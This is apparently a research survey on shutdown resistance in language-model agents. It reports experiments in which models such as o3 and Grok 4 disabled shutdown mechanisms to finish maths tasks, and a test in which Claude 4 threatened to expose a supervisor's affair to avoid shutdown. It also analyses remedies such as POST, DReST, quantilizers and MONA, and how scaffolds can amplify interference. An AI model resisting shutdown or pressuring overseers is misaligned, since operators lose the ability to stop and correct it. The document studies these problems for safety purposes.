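
The largest experiment on shutdown so far is by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. They ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model works in a simulated computer and requests simple maths problems one at a time. Partway through, it gets a warning that its next request will trigger a shutdown. It can make the request and leave the set unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and carry on.

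Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. Adding that instruction to the user prompt reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to accept the shutdown even if its task was unfinished left the rate at 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction to allow shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

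Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user prompt. Developers normally use the system prompt, a set of standing instructions, for rules that should take priority over a user's requests. In the worst case reported, a model interfered in 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

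Without an instruction, the most resistant models did roughly what the First Theorem predicts for an agent that prefers a finished set of problems to an unfinished one. As in Thornley's setting, they gave up almost nothing by interfering. But the theorem doesn't predict which models have that preference, and the thirteen models differed a great deal. The experiment also doesn't test the Third Theorem, since the models did not have to give up anything substantial to keep running.

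When a model is instructed to allow shutdown, the prediction depends on how it regards the request. Thorstad argued that an agent that respects people's wishes will mind defying them, which violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. With the instruction, resistance fell from around 90% to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, which fits his argument well, but Grok 4's rate of 72% fits it badly.

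Error-incoherence has a simple form here. Give interference a value of 1 and compliance a value of 0, and let $p$ be the rate of interference. The squared error is then

$$p = p^2 + p(1-p),$$

so the share due to variance is $1-p$. It is 3% when a model interferes in 97% of trials and 98% when it interferes in 2%. The highest rates in this experiment were therefore highly consistent behaviour. A low rate counts as inconsistent by the same measure, but this is little comfort to an operator whose agent happens to interfere.

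### Three explanations

A model might resist shutdown because it has a drive to preserve itself. It might also resist because its instructions don't make clear whether to finish the problems or allow a shutdown that stops it from finishing. Or reinforcement learning might have given it a habit of completing whatever looks like a graded task.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes experiments on the first two explanations. The researchers built a similar maths test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version, counting a run as compliant only if the model's very next action was to request another problem:

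| Version of the test | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Clearer instruction that the shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| The same, with the model wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

In many of the 93% of runs that did not count as compliant, Gemini tried to submit its answers early or save them, so the 7% figure does not mean that it tried to stop the shutdown in all the others. The measure also differs from Thornley's idea of leaving a button alone, because complying means making the request that triggers the shutdown, and a model that simply stopped working would have failed. The researchers noticed that Gemini sometimes did stop, apparently to accept the shutdown, so their clearer instruction also told it to keep requesting problems. Some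 of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from explaining the expected action, with no change in priorities.

The last two rows are evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation. A model with such a drive should resist more when it faces permanent replacement and still resist after finishing its work. The clearer instructions also worked for o3 and o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. A project published by BlueDot repeated the comparison with o4-mini in Schlatter and colleagues' test environment. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with one of the original prompts and in none of 100 with prompts modelled on DeepMind's.

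A model that shows no resistance in a sample of runs may still resist occasionally. By a standard statistical rule, no resistance in 1,000 runs suggests a true rate below about 0.3%, and none in 100 runs suggests a rate below about 3%. Google DeepMind also warns that resistance might return in a modified version of the test. The researchers did not try their instructions on Grok 4, the model that resisted most after being told to allow a shutdown.

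A commenter on an AI safety forum proposed the explanation based on graded tasks. On this view, reasoning models act as if a hidden grader will score them at the end, as in training, and they sometimes put the imagined score ahead of the written instructions. The commenter tested this with prompts saying that a model would earn points for the user's task until a shutdown notice arrived, and after that only for shutting down. The models resisted shutdown less, and telling them that they would never run again did not noticeably bring the resistance back. The test was informal, and the commenter had adjusted the prompts' wording using two of the models tested.

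Gemini's chains of thought give this explanation some further support. Google DeepMind examined the non-compliant runs and found that in 33% of them, the chain of thought included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The figure was 89% among the smaller number of non-compliant runs in which Gemini had been instructed in advance to comply. Training on puzzles could encourage a model to mistake a shutdown notice for another obstacle in a puzzle.

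The explanations make different predictions:

| Change to the test | Self-preservation | Unclear instructions | Habit of finishing graded tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown comes after the task | Resistance continues | Resistance stops | Resistance stops | It stopped |
| The instruction gives shutdown clear priority | Some resistance continues | Resistance stops | Resistance falls, perhaps not to zero | It stopped for three models, but Grok 4 resisted in 67% of trials under one clarified instruction |
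| The model will never run again | Resistance rises | No change | No change | No change with the clearest instructions, but a rise in an earlier test |
| The shutdown earns the points | Some resistance continues | Resistance stops | Resistance stops | It fell in an informal test |

The team that ran the maths experiment also ran the earlier test in the third row. Every model they tested resisted shutdown more when warned that the computer held the only copy of the model. The researchers thought the warning unrealistic, and it may have prompted a model to play the part of an AI fighting for survival. The result is still consistent with a mild preference for staying on, which clear instructions can outweigh.

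Overall, the data fit a conflict between the task and the shutdown better than a strong survival drive. They are much less useful for distinguishing unclear instructions from a habit of finishing tasks, because such a habit could determine what a model does when its instructions conflict. Grok 4's behaviour is the best evidence for something more than confusion, because the model usually didn't comply with the instruction "Allow the shutdown even if your task is unfinished", which leaves little doubt about what to do.

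The effect of the system prompt is harder to explain, because self-preservation gives no reason for an instruction to work less well there. Perhaps models learn in training that the user's message contains the task that earns the score, and so give that message more weight, but these experiments did not test that.

### Does it matter if there is no survival drive?

The First Theorem requires only that an agent prefer carrying on to stopping, not that it value its own survival. An agent whose only goal is to finish ten maths problems has that preference until it submits the tenth. After that it has nothing to gain by carrying on, so the theorem would lead us to expect such an agent to comply with shutdown, as Gemini always did once it had submitted its answers.

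Two commenters on Google DeepMind's post disagreed about this. One wrote that the interesting question is whether a model works out that avoiding shutdown would help with its task. A firm instruction can outweigh that reasoning without removing it, and developers cannot write an instruction against every unwanted action that would help with a task. The other distinguished narrow reasoning, in which a model avoids one shutdown because it would stop one task, from general reasoning, in which reinforcement learning leaves the model seeking to preserve itself whatever the task. This commenter thought narrow reasoning and obedience to instructions explained everything in the experiment.

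The first replied that the general case needs no separate drive, because a model that applies the narrow reasoning to every task will avoid shutdown on every task. This seems right as far as the theorems go, since they apply to one situation at a time. The distinction still matters for prevention, because an operator can reduce resistance that depends on an unfinished task by making shutdown part of the task or by waiting for a natural stopping point. The operator can't wait, though, if they discover halfway through a job that the agent is doing harm.

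Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer much about catastrophes from the maths experiment. It used only one task, which involved no serious harm, and most of the resistance that continued after models were told to allow shutdown came from one model. He adds that clearer instructions can eliminate the resistance. A more dangerous task could change the result in either direction. A model might be more likely to comply with a request to stop when the danger is obvious, but it might also have a stronger incentive to continue a valuable job than to finish a few sums.

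Tests outside the maths environment have also found resistance. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade Research, the organisation behind the maths experiment, tested a robot in December 2025 and observed some resistance even though its instructions allowed the shutdown. Thorstad also describes an experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to switch it off and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. These tests are artificial, but they cover both interference with a shutdown mechanism and pressure on the person who controls it, and Thornley's second demand forbids both.

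### Is reinforcement learning responsible?

If graded tasks explain why models resist shutdown, reinforcement learning on such tasks should increase that resistance. The clearest test would compare one model before and after that training, with the same prompts and tools, but most of the available evidence is less direct.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models with more reinforcement learning stated a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown in questionnaires. However, these models were trained with human feedback on their answers rather than rewarded for finishing tasks. They also only answered questions, and the same paper cautions that choosing to keep running in a test does not show that a model has a self-preservation objective or motive.

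Comparisons between finished models give mixed evidence on whether reasoning leads to resistance. In the first tests with the maths environment, the only models that resisted after an instruction to allow shutdown were OpenAI reasoning models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, complied with the instruction every time, and Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted at all. Training a model to reason was therefore not enough to produce resistance in that setting. It is also unclear whether more reasoning before deciding causes resistance, because raising the reasoning effort from medium to high made no noticeable difference for most models but more than doubled o4-mini's rate of resistance.

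*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* argues that such differences between companies' models point to particular training choices rather than to something inherent in language models. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size, pre-training data and training to follow instructions. A model that resists less may have been rewarded less for finishing tasks no matter what, or trained more to follow instructions.

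A model can also learn to resist shutdown without any reward. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for sets of ordinary-looking training examples that change a model's behaviour in ways a reader of the examples would not expect. They found 6,575 such sets across eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Each set contained about 150 prompts and responses, and the model learned by imitating the responses. The search used a small model (1.7 billion parameters), but many of the effects carried over to larger models and other model families.

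The results from Ye and colleagues mean that resistance to shutdown in a reasoning model is not enough to show that reinforcement learning caused it, because the cause could be training examples that look harmless. When machine learning researchers read a sample of the data and tried to identify a behaviour it would induce, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ye and colleagues measured what models wrote in response to test prompts, so their results do not show that the models would interfere with a real shutdown mechanism.

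The argument that reinforcement learning explains resistance to shutdown is reasonable but incomplete. Rewarding a model for completing tasks gives it practice at getting around obstacles, and most of the conditions that remove resistance also remove the conflict between shutdown and finishing the task. But some models with similar training comply with shutdown, and other kinds of training can produce similar statements.

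### Putting a search program around the same model

The maths tests by Google DeepMind and BlueDot use a basic scaffold that does not compare alternatives, so the results reflect the model's own choices. The same model inside a search program could behave very differently, depending on how the program combined the model's answers.

A program could, for example, ask the model for several proposed actions and carry out the one that most of them agree on. Hägele and colleagues tested a related method by averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is often impractical for an agent, because it usually can't undo its actions and try again. But the program could collect votes before it acts.

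Majority voting strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. For example, Thorstad reports that Grok 4 proposes interference 72% of the time under one set of instructions and 2% under another. If its proposals are independent, the majority among nine will favour interference about 92% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second.

A maximizing wrapper can instead make a rare tendency common, as best-of-N did in the Shutdown Game. If the wrapper scores each proposal by how many maths problems the agent will finish, a 2% rate of interference becomes about 15% with eight proposals and 87% with 100. Even a true rate of 0.3%, which 1,000 runs without resistance cannot rule out, would become about 95% with 1,000 proposals. A test that calls the model once per decision would give the same low rate whether the developer later added the vote or the wrapper.

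## Can each kind of agent be built so that it accepts shutdown?

The same model can leave a shutdown button alone in one scaffold and interfere with it in another. Anyone proposing a remedy therefore has to specify whether it changes the model or the scaffold, and whether the other can undo the change. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) develops a remedy that developers could write into a planner or train into a model.

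POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A POST agent has preferences between many runs that end in shutdown at the same time, but none between runs that end at different times. It might prefer eight passing tests to three in a one-hour run, yet have no preference between three in a one-hour run and eight in a two-hour run. This preferential gap remains however much either run improves, even if the longer run passes a thousand tests. The agent therefore violates Completeness, which the Second Theorem requires, and lacks the preference between stopping and carrying on that the First Theorem assumes.

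Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference between them if it sometimes picks X and sometimes Y, so a POST agent might resist shutdown at random. He replies that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between runs of guaranteed length. It could still be shut down early after disabling a shutdown button, and could still run for a long time if it left the button alone. Each option allows the same run lengths, but with different probabilities.

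For such mixtures, Thornley adds the condition that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between things it has no preference between. For example, if you don't mind which flavour of ice cream a wheel lands on, you won't bribe the shop to bias the wheel. It follows that the agent picks an option that is better at some lengths and worse at none, however that option changes the chance of each length. Thornley calls this Neutrality. Neutrality+ also covers options that are better at some lengths and worse at others. Under Neutrality+, the agent adds up an option's value at every length and ignores how likely each length is.

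The numbers in this example are invented. Interfering with the button costs one unit of work at either length but makes a long run much more likely:

| Action | Short run | Long run | Expected utility | Neutrality+ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 5, with probability 0.5 | 20, with probability 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Prevent | 4, with probability 0.1 | 19, with probability 0.9 | 17.5 | 23 |

An expected-utility maximizer chooses Prevent, while an agent that follows Neutrality+ chooses Leave. If $u_l(a)$ is the value of action $a$ in a run of length $l$, the two rules are

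$$\text{expected utility: } \sum_l P(l \mid a)\,u_l(a) \qquad\qquad \text{Neutrality+: } \sum_l w_l\,u_l(a).$$

The weights $w_l$ are the same for every action. They are all 1 in the table, but developers can choose other weights to make the agent act as if it faced any set of chances that it cannot change. The agent can still invest. If it is offered $1 now or $3 at a later step that it may not reach, it values the first at 1 + 1 = 2 and the second at 0 + 3 = 3, so it waits.

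### Writing the rule into a planner

Implementing Neutrality+ in a hand-built planner means changing the line of code that computes the score. The scaffold queries the model for the value of each action given each possible shutdown time, then applies the fixed weights. An operator can read this line and test it by changing only the chance that the shutdown button is pressed, which should leave every score the same.

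Getting good predictions is harder. The planner has to know what would happen if it disabled the button and an early shutdown came anyway. If it estimates this from 20 simulated runs, each with a 10% chance of ending early, there is a 12% chance that none do and it has no data for the estimate. The scaffold would need to simulate a shutdown at each chosen time rather than wait for one to occur.

Leave and Prevent can also tie. In the setting of the First Theorem, interference takes no resources, so both options would get the same Neutrality+ total. Thornley argues that real interference almost always takes resources that the agent could have used for its goals. A programmer can also add a penalty for interference. In an ordinary maximizing wrapper, a valuable enough task outweighs any fixed penalty. Under Neutrality+, however, lowering the chance of shutdown adds nothing to the total, so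 any penalty above zero breaks the tie. This makes an imperfect aversion to interference much more useful, although the code must still detect the interference.

### When a neutral agent still interferes

Neutrality+ does not rule out interference that makes a run of a given length more valuable. If Prevent yielded 22 in the long run instead of 19, its total would be 26, which is higher than Leave's. Thornley notes that this could happen if an agent treats surviving after it resisted as evidence that it is powerful, and so expects to achieve more in that case. He replies that such an agent would put very little effort into resisting, because resisting uses resources and Neutrality+ gives no weight to making a long run more likely. In his example, the attempt that takes the least effort raises the chance of a long run from 10% to only 10.01%. This reply is less reassuring for a coding agent,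 since a single easy command might disable its stop process every time.

A neutral agent can also arrange to be shut down only when things are going badly, a problem that Soares and colleagues call managing the news. In Thornley's version, an agent will make $2 whatever happens, and then a coin is tossed. On one result, the agent runs for longer but earns nothing more. On the other, it will probably be shut down, but would earn another $3 if it kept running. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist the shutdown if the $3 is available. A short run is worth $2 with or without the robot. But the robot raises the average value of a long run from $2.50 to about $3.33, because more of the long runs now earn the extra $3. The agent therefore builds the robot if doing so is free.

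By the same arithmetic, the robot is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $0.42. Thornley expects such commitments to be costly, and expects agents to make them in the cheapest way, which will often be easy to notice. The cost may be too low to matter for an agent that can write a background script in a few seconds.

A hand-built planner may be able to avoid this problem, although the method is not part of Thornley's proposal. If the simulation imposes each shutdown time regardless of the coin, a long run is worth $3.50 with or without the robot, and even a tiny cost makes the robot a bad choice. A programmer can impose shutdown times because the simulation is ordinary code, but a trained model would have to learn to reason as if the length of the run were independent of the news.

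### Training a model to be neutral

Ordinary outcome rewards teach a model to prefer whichever length earns more. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents with a different reward, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. They place an agent in the same small grid many times. It collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. On attempt $i$, its reward is

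$$r = \lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}.$$

$c$ is the value of the coins the agent collects, $m$ is the most it could have collected in a run of the same length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $a$ is the number of earlier attempts with the length it has now chosen, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage of a long run, since the best short run and the best long run both score 1. The other factor discourages repetition. Suppose there are two lengths, $\lambda$ is 0.8, and the agent chose the long run on its first two attempts. On the third, another long run multiplies its reward by 0.8, and a short run multiplies it by 1.25. An agent that remembered its earlier attempts could alternate. Cullen and colleagues don't give the agent that memory, so the best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as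 possible. They cite an earlier proof that any policy with the highest expected reward does this.

They trained small neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 976 grids, and tested them on 200 others. No test grid was a rotated or reflected version of a training grid. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 400 written descriptions of similar choices and tested it on 1,000 more, with larger coin values than any it had seen. "Usefulness" is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it chose. "Neutrality" measures how evenly it divides its choices, from 0 if it always picks the same length to 1 for an even split between two. The test results were:

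| Agent | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Language model | Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Language model | DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

Cullen and colleagues had not expected DReST to make the small networks more useful on new grids. They suspect that choosing at random kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely. More varied training grids also improved results. After 20 million steps, PPO agents trained on the full set scored 0.74 for usefulness and 0.81 for neutrality on the test grids, while those trained on only 34 designs, without rotated, reflected or shifted copies, scored 0.51 and 0.52.

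These results show that training can produce the random choice between lengths that POST requires. They give much weaker evidence for Neutrality+, which governs choices between mixtures of lengths. The one test of interference gave the language models 100 prompts in which they could influence a human overseer's decision about when to shut them down. The model trained on the ordinary reward did so 91% of the time, compared with 47% for the DReST model.

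In the sample prompt, leaving the overseer alone brings 21 coins after an early shutdown and 46 after a late one. Influencing the overseer brings only 8 or 30, but makes the late shutdown much more likely. The expected number of coins is 23.5 without influence and 24.5 with it, while the Neutrality+ totals are 67 (21 + 46) and 38 (8 + 30). A model that followed Neutrality+ would therefore never influence the overseer here. A rate of 47% looks more as if the model had learned to choose at random whenever a prompt mentioned early or late shutdown. Thornley expects competent agents to avoid this mistake, and a larger model might avoid it too. Cullen and colleagues leave a proper test of Neutrality+ to future work.

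The language model also gave its answer before its reasons, within a limit of 50 tokens. It then justified whichever option it had picked, so on the same prompt it sometimes gave reasons for pressing the button and sometimes for not pressing it. A reasoning model reasons before it answers, so it might calculate that the longer run brings more coins and then choose it every time. Nobody has yet shown that DReST prevents this. To check, developers would need to give a model room for a long chain of thought, change only the chance of shutdown in each prompt, and see whether its choices stayed the same.

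### What does neutrality cost?

Thorstad objects that making an agent neutral with DReST lowers its performance. In Cullen and colleagues' grids, an agent that always delays its shutdown can often collect more coins in total. A neutral agent delays it only half the time, even if the longer run offers a thousand times as many coins. Its usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because the score compares each run only with others of the same length.

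He compares the agent with someone who argues against paying taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept the money. This person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely.

Thornley had already considered this kind of reasoning, using the example of a driver who refuses to pay $10 to protect a parked car. He replied that the refusal is a mistake because the driver would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than save the money and have a smashed one. A POST agent has no such preference between a short run and a long one, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences. This defends the agent's consistency, but the developer may still prefer the longer run and lose something when the agent doesn't pursue it.

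A better answer to Thorstad is that the loss is limited to cases where the agent can affect how long it runs. In other cases, a neutral agent can plan, invest and compete as well as any other. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness, but point out that an agent would have to always choose the longer run to score well on it, which the method is meant to prevent. They plan to measure ordinary usefulness in agents trained to satisfy Neutrality+.

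Neutrality could do serious harm when an operator uses shutdown as a deterrent. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can work for $1 or steal $2. It then earns another $100 if nobody shuts it down, and its chance of avoiding shutdown is 99% if it works and 1% if it steals. On average, working brings $100 and stealing brings $3. A neutral agent steals, because stealing brings $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down. Thornley replies that its owners can shut it down and retrain it to disvalue theft. That works if the first theft does little harm, but an operator could not rely on the threat of shutdown to prevent that theft.

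### When the scaffold and the model follow different rules

One team may train a model to be neutral and another may build a scaffold for it. Cullen and colleagues tested their language models without a search program, so what follows is inferred from the rules and some arithmetic.

Suppose training has removed a model's preference between short and long runs, and the model now delays its shutdown half the time. A maximizing wrapper samples eight answers from the model and picks the one with the highest expected number of coins. If the long run brings more coins, the wrapper restores a preference for it. It picks the short run only when all eight samples do, so it delays shutdown 99.6% of the time.

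The overseer test gives a similar result. If the DReST model proposed influencing the overseer in 47% of independent samples, and a wrapper scored every proposal by expected coins as in the sample prompt, the combined agent would influence the overseer about 99.4% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did by itself. A model that had fully learned Neutrality+ would do better because it would rarely propose interference, but a wrapper that sampled hundreds of proposals could still find one that interfered.

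A scaffold can have this effect without computing a maximum. For example, a scaffold might restart a task whenever a run ends without finishing it, up to three attempts in all. If short runs leave the task unfinished and long runs complete it, a model that chooses evenly between the two will end with a long run 87.5% of the time. Retraining the model on its successful runs would then teach it to prefer long ones.

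To avoid this, developers could give the wrapper the same neutral score as the model. If each candidate has a definite length, the wrapper could also keep the best candidate of each length and choose among them at random.

In the opposite arrangement, a neutral wrapper chooses each step for a reasoning model that wants, in Thornley's weak sense, to keep running. This arrangement has a different weakness, because the wrapper may have no harmless step to choose. The model can plan at length before it proposes a step, and one step may be a script that does an hour of work. If 90% of the model's scripts also block the stop command, there is a 43% chance that all eight candidates do.

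Even when the model proposes a script that leaves the stop command alone, the wrapper may not pick it. A neutral score gives no credit for a longer run, but it penalizes interference only for the effort it wastes. A script that blocks the stop command, wasting the equivalent of one passing test, still scores higher if it passes three more tests for unrelated reasons. If the predictor misses the blocking, the score subtracts nothing for it. Shorter steps would give the wrapper more chances to detect interference, but it would still choose only among the model's proposals, and a script might itself contain a search program with its own objective.

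Developers would therefore need to test the model and scaffold together, and repeat the tests whenever they changed the number of samples, the score or the rule for restarting.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong's utility indifference also removes the benefit of avoiding a button press by raising the payoff for shutdown to match what the agent expects from carrying on. In the worked example, both lengths would be worth 20 under Leave and 19 under Prevent, so the agent would leave the button alone.

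An indifferent agent behaves differently from one that satisfies Neutrality+ when shutdown is likely. Suppose an investment costs 3 now and returns 10 only in a long run, which has a 1% chance of happening. An indifferent agent acts as if the long run were certain, so it values the investment at 7 and invests. A neutral agent that gives the short run a weight of 0.99 and the long run a weight of 0.01 would value the investment at about −2.9 and decline it. Thornley counts this as an advantage of his proposal. He also counts it as an advantage that DReST is a training method, while Armstrong's original proposal only specifies a utility function.

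In a planner, the correction is written in code, and an operator can check that the two payoffs match for every action. In a trained model, compensatory rewards for stopped runs could serve the same purpose. Developers would have to check that the compensation was accurate for each kind of task, and then test the model on interruptions that did not occur in training.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a replacement for maximizers. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by score and samples from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities. This raises any action's probability by at most a factor of $1/q$.

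In the Shutdown Game, the base probability of disconnecting the button is 0.1%. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ disconnects it at most 10% of the time, while best-of-1,000 with an accurate scorer disconnects it 63% of the time. A scaffold could approximate this quantilizer by drawing 1,000 candidates and picking one of the best ten at random.

The limit applies to each decision separately. An agent that made 50 decisions, each with a 10% chance of disconnecting the button, would almost certainly disconnect it eventually. To prevent this, the developer would have to apply the rule to whole plans or use a much larger $q$.

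A quantilizer is mainly code, though a model could learn to imitate one. Its safety depends on its base distribution, where reinforcement learning may already have made interference with shutdown common. To check this, developers would sample from the exact model inside the scaffold, measure how often it interferes, and multiply that rate by $1/q$ to get an upper bound for the quantilizer. Even 1,000 samples without interference can't rule out a true rate of 0.3% in the model, which would allow a rate of 30% in the quantilizer when $q = 0.01$.

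### Separate objectives in a fixed order

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, divides an agent's utility into five parts. In order of priority, the agent should wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task. It maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \alpha_i U_i,$$

with weights $\alpha_i$ far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a violation of the others. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1, while deference has a weight of 73. Acting without waiting changes the deference score from 1 to −1 and costs 146, but the task can add at most 20.

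Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. They point out that this priority is hard to learn from people's choices, because people want the agent to stop only when they have asked it to.

In a hand-built planner, ranked objectives are easy to write. The code can compare options on deference first, and on the task only when they tie on every higher-ranked objective. Because the agent waits for a person's approval before it acts, the approval process limits how useful it can be. A trained model would have to learn each objective separately and accurately. Nayebi criticises common training methods for merging all norms into one learned score, which doesn't guarantee that the model will put obedience first when it conflicts with the task.

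Nayebi proves that small errors in the learned objectives, or in the agent's planning, lead to a correspondingly small chance of violation in a single decision. The version for many steps has a restrictive condition. It requires every safety margin to exceed

$$2(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5)\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $B$ is the limit on the task's value. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is always less than $\alpha_4$, and the first three weights are each larger than $\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is below 1, which means that $\gamma$ is below one ninth. Such an agent gives a reward one step away less than a ninth of the value of an immediate one, so the theorem does not cover agents that plan far ahead.

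To check such an agent, developers would measure the error in each objective and compare it with the margins. Nayebi also proves that checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate these conditions. He presents the framework as a guide to what developers should estimate, not as a finished solution for current language models.

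### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method that researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action for rewards that arrive many steps later. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgment of whether it helps reach the goal. The overseer looks ahead so that the agent does not have to learn long plans from later rewards.

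Suppose disabling a stop command reduces an agent's reward by 1 now and increases it by 5 later. Under ordinary training, the agent would gain 4 overall. Under MONA, it would only lose 1, unless the overseer approved of disabling the command. This addresses the patience that the Third Theorem relies on while keeping some of patience's advantages, because the overseer can approve actions whose benefits come later.

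The MONA paper tests its method on reward hacking that takes several steps, not on shutdown. The method also leaves the model free to plan within one step, so a single script that disabled the stop command and finished the job could earn the whole reward at once. A hand-coded planner could follow the same principle by looking one step ahead and scoring each action by an overseer's approval.

Developers can confirm from the training code that no later reward counts towards an earlier step. They could then test the model on tasks where interfering with the shutdown button brings a benefit only several steps later, and on tasks where the benefit comes within one step. A model that leaves the button alone in the first kind of task could still interfere in the second.
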